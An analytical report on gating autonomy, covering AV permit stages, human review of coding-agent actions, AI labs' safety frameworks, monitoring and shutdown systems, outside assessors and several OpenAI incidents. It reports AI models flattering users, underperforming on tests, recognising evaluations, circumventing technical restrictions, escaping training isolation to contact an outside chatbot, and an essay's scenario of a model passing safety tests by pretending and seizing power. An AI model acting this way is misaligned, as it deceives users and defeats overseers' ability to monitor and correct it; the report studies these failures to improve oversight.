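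| Stage | Who is in control | Miles required at this stage, light vehicles | Miles required at this stage, heavy vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | The system, with a test driver ready to take over | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Driverless testing | The system | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Commercial deployment | The system, with paying customers | – | – |

A company needs at least 100,000 test miles before it can deploy a light vehicle and 1 million before it can deploy a heavy one. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) adds that 200,000 of the heavy vehicle's miles must be in California. Sierra Daily News reports that manufacturers must also prepare a structured safety case covering hardware, software and operations. Seven kinds of change, from a different level of automation to different days of operation, require a modified permit and more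 test miles.

The mileage requirement is good at exposing common faults. A fault that occurs on average once every 10,000 miles has a 99% chance of appearing within 50,000 miles. The chance falls to 63% for a fault that occurs once every 50,000 miles, and to 5% for one that occurs once every million miles. Deaths are far rarer, and the 275 million death-free miles in RAND's calculation are 2,750 times California's requirement for light vehicles.

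Some test miles are also more informative than others. Driving the same quiet streets for 50,000 miles provides little evidence about how a car handles heavy rain or roadworks. In the first stage, the test driver prevents many of the failures that the company wants to count, so engineers have to work out afterwards what the car would have done without the intervention. A distance requirement sets only how much experience a company must collect, so the safety case has to show that the car drives well enough.

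California has also demoted a company to an earlier stage. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. By then Cruise's cars had driven millions of miles without anyone at the wheel. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing but let it keep its permit to test with a driver, which is the first stage in the table.

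The DMV gave two reasons, that the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It said the company had not at first disclosed that the car had pulled over. Cruise disputed this. A regulator that relies on a company's records cannot judge the cars if it doubts the records, so withholding evidence is a sensible reason for demotion whatever the accident rate. The refund company could apply the same principle to its supplier, or to a team that fails to log its misses.

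Cruise's case also shows how damaging a late demotion can be. Within days the company stopped driverless operation throughout the United States, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business. The accident was unusual, and pulling over is normally the safe thing to do after a collision. A mileage count probably wouldn't have revealed that the software might pull over with a person under the car.

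### How programmers hand over authority

Programmers have used a form of escalate-only mode for code review. In 2025, GitHub's Copilot reviewer could comment on a proposed change but could not approve or block it, and its reviews did not count towards a project's required approvals.

Agents that write and run code usually have more authority, and their users often decide how much. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can have it ask for permission before each action or let it act without asking. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic data from February 2026 showing that new users let the agent take all its actions without asking in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with roughly 750 sessions behind them. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of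 turns compared with 5% for new users.

Experienced users may be replacing approval of every step with general supervision, stepping in when something looks wrong, which would be a reasonable form of promotion. But the figures may also reflect longer turns. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, each prompt set off about five actions when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and 12 when the user seemed to be an expert. Expertise at a task is not the same as time spent with the tool, but if experienced users' turns are also more than twice as long, they may interrupt no more often per action than beginners do. The experienced group would also be missing people who gave up on the tool early.

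*SWE-chat* (2026), an independent collection of real sessions, gives a somewhat different picture. Users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and objected to its work after roughly 46% of prompts. They objected about as often when the agent wrote all the code as when they wrote part of it themselves. Yet the code that agents wrote alone introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for shared code and 0.12 for code that people wrote alone. The projects may have differed in other ways, but frequent objections do not guarantee that users notice security faults. Unlike a misplaced button, a missing security check has no visible effect until somebody exploits it.

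These users give the agent more autonomy out of habit, without an exam or a pass mark. When *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) asked developers what would lead them to grant more autonomy, 59% of the answers mentioned limits on what the agent could do, a clear view of its actions or a way to undo them. About a third mentioned limits, and about a fifth mentioned ways to reverse mistakes. Developers who found monitoring the agent more demanding also agreed more strongly that they approved code they did not fully understand.

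### How well people review

An approval rate is weak evidence of how carefully people review requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, but a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% if one request in 1,000 were dangerous. To distinguish careful review from automatic clicking, one needs to know which requests should have been refused.

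Anthropic ran a study with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. They refused the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%). An automatic check, in which a second model examines each command, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

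| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the automatic check alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the automatic check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, where the company most needed a human check. The two checks thus missed some of the same commands.

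The 13.6% rate can't be assumed to hold for all programmers, because the testers were working in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it used the study to justify making the automatic check the default. The article does not report the check's false alarm rate in this study, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Still, a result this low is a reason to measure how well human approval works before treating it as a strong safeguard.

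Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A severe harmful action that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

Other experiments show two reasons why reviewers fail. The first is automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The drop was smaller but still large for the most experienced, from about 82% to about 46%.

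The second is rarity. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in pictures of cluttered luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Screening radiologists face such conditions too. They read hundreds of images a week, most without any sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

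Escalate-only mode makes this worse for the cases the system does not flag. In the earlier example, staff at the refund company saw 20 frauds in 1,000 requests, or one in 50. Once the agent has flagged 116 requests, the other 884 contain only two frauds, or one in 442. As the agent improves, frauds become rarer among the unflagged requests, and staff become more likely to overlook those that remain. Automation bias also makes staff more likely to overlook them.

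### Planted cases and limits on volume

Planted cases are test cases with known answers that an organisation mixes into ordinary work. Airports, for example, insert images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff examine. The refund company could plant five old frauds a day among the unflagged requests, with new names and dates, and have the payment system reject any that staff approve. If staff caught 45 of the 50 frauds planted over ten days, their catch rate would be 90%, with a 95% interval from 78% to 97%. With 200 planted frauds and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to 85–94%.

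The company can use the catch rate to correct its count of the agent's misses. If staff find 42 frauds in a month among the requests that the agent did not flag, and they catch 70% of planted frauds, a better estimate is 42 / 0.7 = 60 misses. This holds only if the planted frauds are as hard to recognise as the real ones. Like an AI system with evaluation awareness, staff who learn to spot planted cases by their old product codes will look more careful than they are.

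Planting five frauds a day would also raise the share of frauds among unflagged requests from 0.2% to 0.8%, or about one in 127. That is still well below the 2% that staff saw before the agent arrived, so planting so few is mainly useful for measurement. Restoring the old share would take about 16 a day. The company could test whether this would make staff more careful with real frauds by planting different numbers for different teams and having a second group recheck a random sample of each team's decisions.

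Limiting the volume of requests is a simpler remedy, and Anthropic's study gives it some support. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of the decline may come from differences between the testers who reached 50 requests and those who did not. A limit would not have solved the problem, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

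Changing what people have to approve may help more. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its requests for individual actions. Many of those plan rejections are about taste, not safety. But plans come up less often and show what the agent is trying to achieve, which gives the user something to judge. The refund company could similarly group related requests, so that a clerk sees six $49 claims from one address together instead of separately.

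Anthropic's solution is to let the automatic check decide most actions and to return to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This greatly reduces approval requests, but it also gives up the main protection of escalate-only mode, because nobody reviews a dangerous command that the check allows. In the planted-command study, the check allowed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. An organisation should know how often its reviewers catch problems in such changes before it counts their approval as a gate.

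## What AI laboratories' published procedures require

AI laboratories publish their rules for deciding whether to train, use and release their most capable models. These documents are good evidence of what a laboratory has promised but weak evidence of what it does, because the same company writes the rules, runs the exam and decides whether the result counts.

### OpenAI's two reports

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability that could lead to severe harm: helping with biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and doing AI research that improves AI itself. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For each kind of ability, it describes two levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model is at High if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningfully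 more help in making a known biological threat than the tools of 2021 did. It is at Critical if, for example, it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat.

A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical needs them while OpenAI is still developing it. OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards for Critical models when it wrote the framework, so it promised to halt further development of any such model until it had. The steps before a release are:

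1. A review starts when a new or updated deployment has a plausible chance of reaching a level that no existing report on safeguards covers. This includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, much more capable agents that only its staff will use, and changes such as publishing a model's weights.
2. OpenAI runs automated tests. For each test it has already fixed an "indicative threshold", a score suggesting that the model may have reached High or Critical. Testers use the strongest settings and a version of the model that almost never refuses.
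3. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders. The group decides that the model has reached the level, decides that it has not, or asks for deeper tests, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts.
4. If the model has reached the level, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the harm could happen, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains.
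5. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards inadequate and suggests changes, such as a narrower release.
6. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

The indicative thresholds are frozen, but in step 3 the group weighs all the evidence and does not have to conclude that the model is at High when a score is above the threshold. The refund company would have a similar rule if more than 10 misses usually meant failure but a committee could decide otherwise. This flexibility is reasonable because automated tests only approximate the ability of concern and may contain errors. But an outsider cannot easily tell whether a committee is correcting a faulty exam or explaining away an inconvenient score.

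The framework offers some protection against this. OpenAI promises to record the group's decisions and reasons, to give employees a summary on request, and to publish its reasoning for major releases, though it may shorten or redact what it publishes. A refund company that let its chief executive overrule a failed exam should likewise record each override to show whether the gate ever stops anything.

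If a model underperforms on purpose, the framework says OpenAI may also replace its score with a cautious upper estimate of its real ability. For example, if a model scores 40% on a test with an indicative threshold of 60%, but testers estimate that it could have scored up to 65%, the upper estimate puts it over the threshold. The rule depends on noticing the underperformance, which the experiments on evaluation awareness suggest will be difficult.

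Another clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. The argument is that one laboratory's safeguards prevent little harm when people can get the same help elsewhere. However, a second laboratory with the same clause could then relax its safeguards too, as long as they remained slightly stricter than OpenAI's.

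### The planned rewrite

OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. In August 2026 it said its Astra model might have reached that level in cybersecurity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its whole safety rulebook. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* described the plan more mildly, as an intention to "evolve" the framework. Both articles reported on OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

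As of late November 2026, OpenAI seems not to have replaced the April 2025 version, but it has published parts of a newer procedure, including guidelines for safety cases in September and a description of its reviews in November. Its current requirements are therefore spread across several documents of different standing, some of which describe current practice while others state an aim.

### Gates before internal use and during training

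OpenAI's November description, *Managing frontier AI risk*, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before moving to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards, according to a Japanese news report on the description, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

| Stage | What the model can reach | Evidence or controls required |
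|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment without internet access | Isolation, with monitoring of all the model's activity |
| Internal deployment | The internet, staff messages, OpenAI's source code and its internal systems | Tests of alignment and of how easily others can monitor the model, then continued monitoring |
| External deployment | Users' own tasks and tools | More safety tests, simulated attacks, a published system card and, for the most capable models, tests by outsiders |

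The gate before internal deployment is the main addition to the 2025 framework, which applied to internal systems only in certain cases. OpenAI calls the move out of isolation a large change in risk, because the model's actions can then affect the systems that build and run its successors. Before that move, some tests check for particular failures, such as getting around a security restriction, and others replay staff programming sessions with the new model. The Safety Advisory Group may review decisions at each stage.

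If a model is easy to monitor, its reasoning shows, for instance, when it plans to cheat. A company could misuse this test as a pass mark by training models until their reasoning looked open, which might produce models that write what the monitor expects.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argues that developers should have to write structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and is still writing the framework.

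A safety case argues from stated assumptions that a system is safe enough, whereas an exam checks a score against a pass mark. The refund company might claim that its agent can lose at most $1,000 a day through fraud, even if it misses every case, because about 20 fraudulent requests arrive each day and the payment system rejects any refund over $50. A reviewer should look for the weak assumption, which here is the number of fraudulent requests. If fraudsters learned of the limit and sent 100 requests a day, the loss could reach $5,000. The safety case should therefore name a daily number of refund requests at which the company will withdraw the agent's authority.

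For training runs, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists what OpenAI wants such a case to cover:

- Developers should clean the training tasks so that models do not earn rewards for cheating.
- They should measure whether the model recognises tests, and set levels at which this blocks further progress.
- They should attack their own isolated environments, using versions of the model in training, and close the gaps they find.
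- They should keep the records of agents' actions in storage that nobody can alter.
- They should have a monitor that can call a member of staff and pause the run automatically.

The second item is the closest to a frozen pass mark. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

By November, part of this had become a working rule. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, any research task at OpenAI in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. Each task has an identifier in a central system called Control Room, and the software that runs the model requests permission from Control Room before producing output. Staff or a monitoring model can stop a task, which ends its output within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, frontier research models also stop. This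 resembles Shajari's design, in which the system that carries out an action checks that the authority for it is still valid.

How well this works also depends on how quickly people decide to use it. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI told staff in August to pause suspicious activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary was false. In September, an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot through a gap in its isolation. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to check three minutes later, but staff took 2.5 hours to stop the work. An agent that acts every ten seconds can take 900 actions in 2.5 hours, but only three or four in 35 seconds. Control Room shortens the last step, after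 somebody has given the order to stop, but most of the delay in September came before that order.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, and Help Net Security reports that the stricter environments have added significant costs and delays to frontier research.

OpenAI says it bases decisions about training and release on scores from fixed exams, but also on observations from training and internal use, experiments, and agents that search for ways to make a model misbehave. When such a search finds a new kind of failure, staff turn it into a fixed test for later models. Combining these kinds of evidence gives a better picture of the model than one exam would, but it makes the decision harder for an outsider to reproduce, because nobody has published in advance how much each kind counts.

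### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once worked in much the same way. OpenAI notes that its two reports parallel those in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic also promised to pause development if it could not provide adequate safeguards for a model.

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, with goals for its safety work, and regular Risk Reports, which assess its models and safeguards together. The consequence of a bad exam result now depends partly on competitors' progress, which the exam doesn't measure. Anthropic could pause over one model and, a year later, continue developing another with the same abilities and the same inadequate safeguards because a competitor had caught up.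 Supporters of the change can argue that a pause by one company achieves little if less careful competitors continue.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its September 2025 version, defines "critical capability levels" and sets an alert threshold below each one to allow for progress between tests. Suppose a score of 80% corresponds to a critical level and scores can rise by up to 15 points from one test to the next. If the alert were also set at 80%, a model could score 79% on one test and 94% on the next, with no warning before it passed the critical level. Setting the alert at 65% would give the laboratory a warning before the model reached 80%, provided that the 15-point estimate was right.

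Once a model reaches one of the levels, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before releasing the model externally and, for levels that concern AI research, before using it internally on a large scale. So all three companies now use structured arguments about risk, but only some of these arguments can prevent a model's deployment.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main document | Preparedness Framework (April 2025), with later additions | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 (February 2026) | Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) |
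| What starts a review | A deployment that may reach a new level, or a move between stages | Regular Risk Reports | A model that reaches an alert threshold or a critical level |
| Who decides | Leadership, after advice from an internal group | Leadership | Internal governance bodies |
| What follows if safeguards are inadequate | No release at High; no further development at Critical | A possible pause, depending on Anthropic's lead | No release until the company accepts the safety case |
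| Exam and pass marks fixed beforehand | Indicative thresholds are, but the final decision is a judgement | Levels of concern are, in words; the decision is a judgement | Alert thresholds are, but the final decision is a judgement |
| Whether outsiders can check | Partly, through system cards and assessors with limited access | Partly, through published reports and some outside review | Partly, through published reports |

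None of the three companies has committed to a published score that would automatically determine whether a model is released. At each company, the people who make the final decision also have commercial reasons to release the model.

### Where the first gate belongs

By the time a model reaches a gate before public release, the laboratory has already stored it, and staff may have used it for months. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) accepts that tests before release can prevent many harms, but points out that thieves could steal an unreleased model's weights, people inside the company could misuse the model, or it could act against the company's intentions. METR therefore wants laboratories to forecast a model's abilities before training it, test for dangerous abilities earlier and strengthen security throughout development.

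*Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), an essay from the forecasting group AI Futures, goes further and argues that delaying public release can itself increase risk. The argument runs as follows:

1. A laboratory uses a new model internally to help build its successor.
2. If that model has aims its developers did not intend, or serves only a few people, it can pass those aims on.
3. By the time a successor is able to seize power, its aims are already set, and it may be able to pass a safety test by pretending.
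4. A gate before public release therefore comes too late for the most serious danger, and intervention has to come before step 1.
5. Meanwhile, a long delay keeps the public, outside researchers and governments from seeing what AI can do, and leaves the strongest models in the hands of a few people.

The essay tentatively concludes that laboratories should not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. If a laboratory finishes a new model every four months, uses it internally at once and releases it to the public four months later, the public will always be one generation behind. If internal models speed up research so that a new one arrives every two months, the same delay leaves the public two generations behind.

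The strongest reason for delay is misuse. A model that helps people make biological weapons is more dangerous in millions of hands than in a few hundred, whatever its own aims. According to the essay, delay probably reduces this risk in the short term, but the advantage should shrink over one to five years, because early release shows people which dangers are real and lets more of them prepare defences. This is more plausible for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, because a software company can often fix a weakness within days of learning about it, while a vaccine takes far longer.

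Public release also lets competitors use a model for their own research or train cheaper models on its answers. The essay describes this as perhaps the largest drawback of early release, because it speeds up AI development everywhere and reduces the most advanced laboratory's lead. It argues, without measurements, that the benefits are greater, but adds that delaying release might also be a useful first step towards delaying internal use.

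A limited release gives outside specialists early access to the model and lets the laboratory pause access if something goes wrong, as OpenAI did during internal use of its model for long tasks. According to the essay, a release to selected partners loses most of the benefits of a public one because the wider public does not learn what the model can do. This objection has less force if the purpose of the release is to find faults, which a few hundred careful users may do well.

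For models that can nearly automate AI research, the essay proposes that companies release each model publicly before using it for that research, reversing the usual order. As with the refund company's $50 limit, a new system would start with work where its mistakes do the least damage, which rules out building its own successor. But a public release is hard to undo, so this order is right only if public misuse is a smaller danger than using the model for AI research first.

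METR and the AI Futures essay agree that laboratories need a gate before internal use, and OpenAI now says it has one. METR and the essay differ in how much they emphasize the gate before public release. If a laboratory tightens only that gate, the gap between what its staff use and what the public can see will grow, which is the outcome the essay warns about.

### How long a test should last

A release gate gives little protection if testers have no time to evaluate the system. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* finds similar testing times in two documents from 2025. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most of the serious risks it covers and most evaluation methods. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, states that at least 20 business days are often necessary for substantially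 new systems.

Among recent models, GPT-5 has the longest documented pre-release access. METR received it on 10 July 2025, 20 weekdays before OpenAI released it on 7 August. METR spent about three weeks on active testing and shared its first results on 1 August, which left three full working days before the release. Three days is enough time to write a warning, but hardly enough for the company to investigate a serious finding, change the model and test it again. A minimum access period should therefore include time to respond as well as time to test.

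Twenty business days is also short for work that people have to do by hand. If testers find 300 suspicious records and need half an hour for each, one person working 40 hours a week will take almost four weeks to read them. More staff can shorten the reading, but not a project that takes an agent five days. Testers can run many such projects at once, but only five in a row within four weeks, so they have few chances to learn from one and redesign the next.

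Anna Wang proposes a minimum test period that starts when a laboratory files a hash of the model with an auditor. A laboratory that gave testers an early version and released a later one would have to explain why the hashes differ. The auditor needs only the hash, so the filing doesn't create another copy of the model that somebody could steal.

The proposal would need rules about what the hash covers. If it covers only the weights, the laboratory could change the instructions, tools or filters during the test period without restarting it. If it covers everything, even a small safety fix would restart the test period, and a laboratory close to its release date might leave the fault unfixed. One solution is to let the auditor approve narrow corrections, as long as the laboratory repeats the tests they could affect.

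A laboratory could also file the hashes of 50 versions on the same day and wait four weeks to decide which to release. All 50 would have met the minimum period, although testers might have examined only one. The period should start only when the laboratory has named its candidate and the testers can use it. The auditor also needs a way to confirm that the model serving the public matches the registered hash. If the laboratory files the hash just before public release, the rule doesn't cover internal use. To address METR's concern, the laboratory would have to file before its own staff receive the model.

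### Outside assessors

The weakest part of all these procedures is that each company judges its own compliance. In September 2026 Anthropic said it would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under a voluntary accord with the White House.

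| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | About six weeks, with a longer follow-up planned for early 2027 |
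| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

The details come mostly from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by thezvi, who welcomes the choice of organisations but says the access falls well short of Altman's promise. None of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which matters most for published procedures. Transluce's planned follow-up comes closest, because it would include information on how test results affect release decisions. As described, the agreements lead to reports and advice but do not give an assessor the power to stop a release.

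Under the publication terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the public has no other way to learn about those models.

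Assessors' access to employees is also disputed. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that assessors may talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If any other employee contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that outsiders rely on employees to tell them what they have missed, and that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. Three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed call the terms a retreat from Altman's promise and think they make it easy to hide problems.

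OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that it expects to make the assessments deeper, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Some restrictions are reasonable, since the assessors see unreleased models and security systems. But an employee with something to report may not come forward if the company has to know about it first. The refund company would have the same problem on a smaller scale if it hired an auditor to check its log of exam attempts but let the engineers' manager choose which engineers the auditor could meet.

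### What the law adds

Some of these promises now have legal backing. *Beware delaying public deployment* summarises the main duties:

- The EU's AI Act presumes that a general model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer has to notify the authorities, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and protect it against theft.
- California's law SB 53 applies its strictest duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Before they release such a model, they have to publish a report on their assessments of catastrophic risk and the part that outside evaluators played.
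- New York's RAISE Act brings in similar duties from the start of 2027.

The essay's criticism that these laws act mainly at the point of public release does not fully apply to SB 53, which also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. However, this reporting requirement does not oblige a developer to stop when it identifies a risk.

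OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. It builds on the company's Preparedness Framework, which includes internal practices that go beyond current law. Under the governance framework, OpenAI estimates the likelihood and severity of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its work on harmful manipulation is still at an early stage and relies more on measures outside the model.

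These laws generally require a company to have and publish a procedure, but let it choose the exam and the pass mark. SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which turns some promises into legal duties but gives developers a reason to promise less. For example, a company could replace "we will not release a model that scores above 60%" with "we will consider the totality of the evidence", which is almost impossible to violate. A regulator could counter this by requiring each framework to state in advance what result would stop a release.

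### Twelve frameworks scored

A 2025 assessment compared the published frameworks of twelve AI companies with good practice in other safety-critical industries. The assessors used 65 criteria in four groups, covering how a company identifies risks, analyses and evaluates them, reduces them, and organises responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 52%.

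The gap between 35% and 52% is the more useful result for a company because it consists of practices that at least one competitor has already put in writing. Scoring above 52% would require practices that none of the twelve had adopted. The assessors found that most companies had not set numerical limits on the risk they would accept or said which abilities would make them pause development, so a company can run a demanding exam without having defined a pass mark.

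The scores depend on how the assessors chose and weighted the criteria. They rate only the written frameworks, so they don't show whether a company follows its framework or is more careful than it requires. The frameworks have also changed since the assessment. In February 2026, Anthropic removed a commitment of a kind the assessors had found to be rare.

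## Cases and surveys of gates in practice

Four decisions at OpenAI between April 2025 and September 2026 give some idea of how a company responds to inconvenient test results, because OpenAI or journalists described both the evidence and the outcome. Surveys of other companies add numbers but much less detail.

### An update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it was too eager to please. VentureBeat (2025) reported complaints that it supported even delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI's own review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), lists the checks that an update had to go through:

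- Automated tests on fixed sets of questions measured ability, personality and general usefulness.
- Experienced staff talked to the model and judged how it behaved, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks".
- Safety tests, which could block a release, looked mostly for direct harm by malicious users.
- In a small A/B test, some users received the new model, and OpenAI compared their ratings and usage with those of other users.

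OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, or flattery, although its written guidelines for models discourage it and staff had discussed the risk. It had tests for deception and made-up answers but used them mainly to track progress.

The automated tests looked good, and the users in the A/B test liked the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response and now says this was the wrong decision. The review does not name the people who made the decision. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the A/B test over the testers.

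The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a training reward based on the same kind of rating. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, whether or not its answers are better. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately, so a company also needs to test the combination it plans to release.

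OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could do this because it runs the model itself and had kept the old version.

Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its review and promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release.

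The new policy gives testers' doubts more weight but doesn't specify how much. People can easily overestimate such doubts after a failure. Suppose testers feel uneasy about eight of 20 updates, and one of those eight turns out badly. A rule that blocked all eight would prevent one failure and hold back seven good updates. The company could instead require a targeted test whenever a tester records a doubt, and set the pass mark before running it. For GPT-4o, this would have meant finding out what felt off and writing a short test for it.

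### Restoring access to a long-running model

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused and then restored staff access to the internal long-task model described earlier. The model had looked for ways around technical restrictions where earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user. Some of its steps looked acceptable individually but together led to results nobody would have approved.

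OpenAI made four changes before it restored access:

1. It turned the failures into new tests.
2. It trained the model to keep following instructions during long sessions.
3. It added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session and alert the user.
4. It gave users a clearer view of each session and more control over it.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards switched on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access based on this evidence. Several weeks later, it reported that it had seen no serious circumvention since.

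The account does not include the number of replays, a pass mark or who made the decision. With 20 independent replays and no serious misses, the rate of serious misses could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The replayed situations had also prompted the new safeguards, so they were closer to development cases than to a sealed exam.

The decision also depended on the severity ratings. One of the misses that OpenAI rated as minor was a command that would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop on that system. It did no damage because it timed out, but it might not count as minor if rated by the harm it could have done. A company that makes severity part of a gate should decide before the test whether to rate actual or potential harm.

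When the monitor pauses a session, the user decides whether the model may continue. The user wants the work finished and may approve a dangerous action, as most testers in Anthropic's planted-command study did. OpenAI could check this safeguard by planting known violations. It has been adjusting the system, which was deliberately cautious at first, to reduce unnecessary interruptions, and would have to repeat the replay test after each adjustment.

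### Astra's permissions by user and function

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in the company's framework, and later confirmed this. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes that level as the potential to find and exploit unknown weaknesses across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

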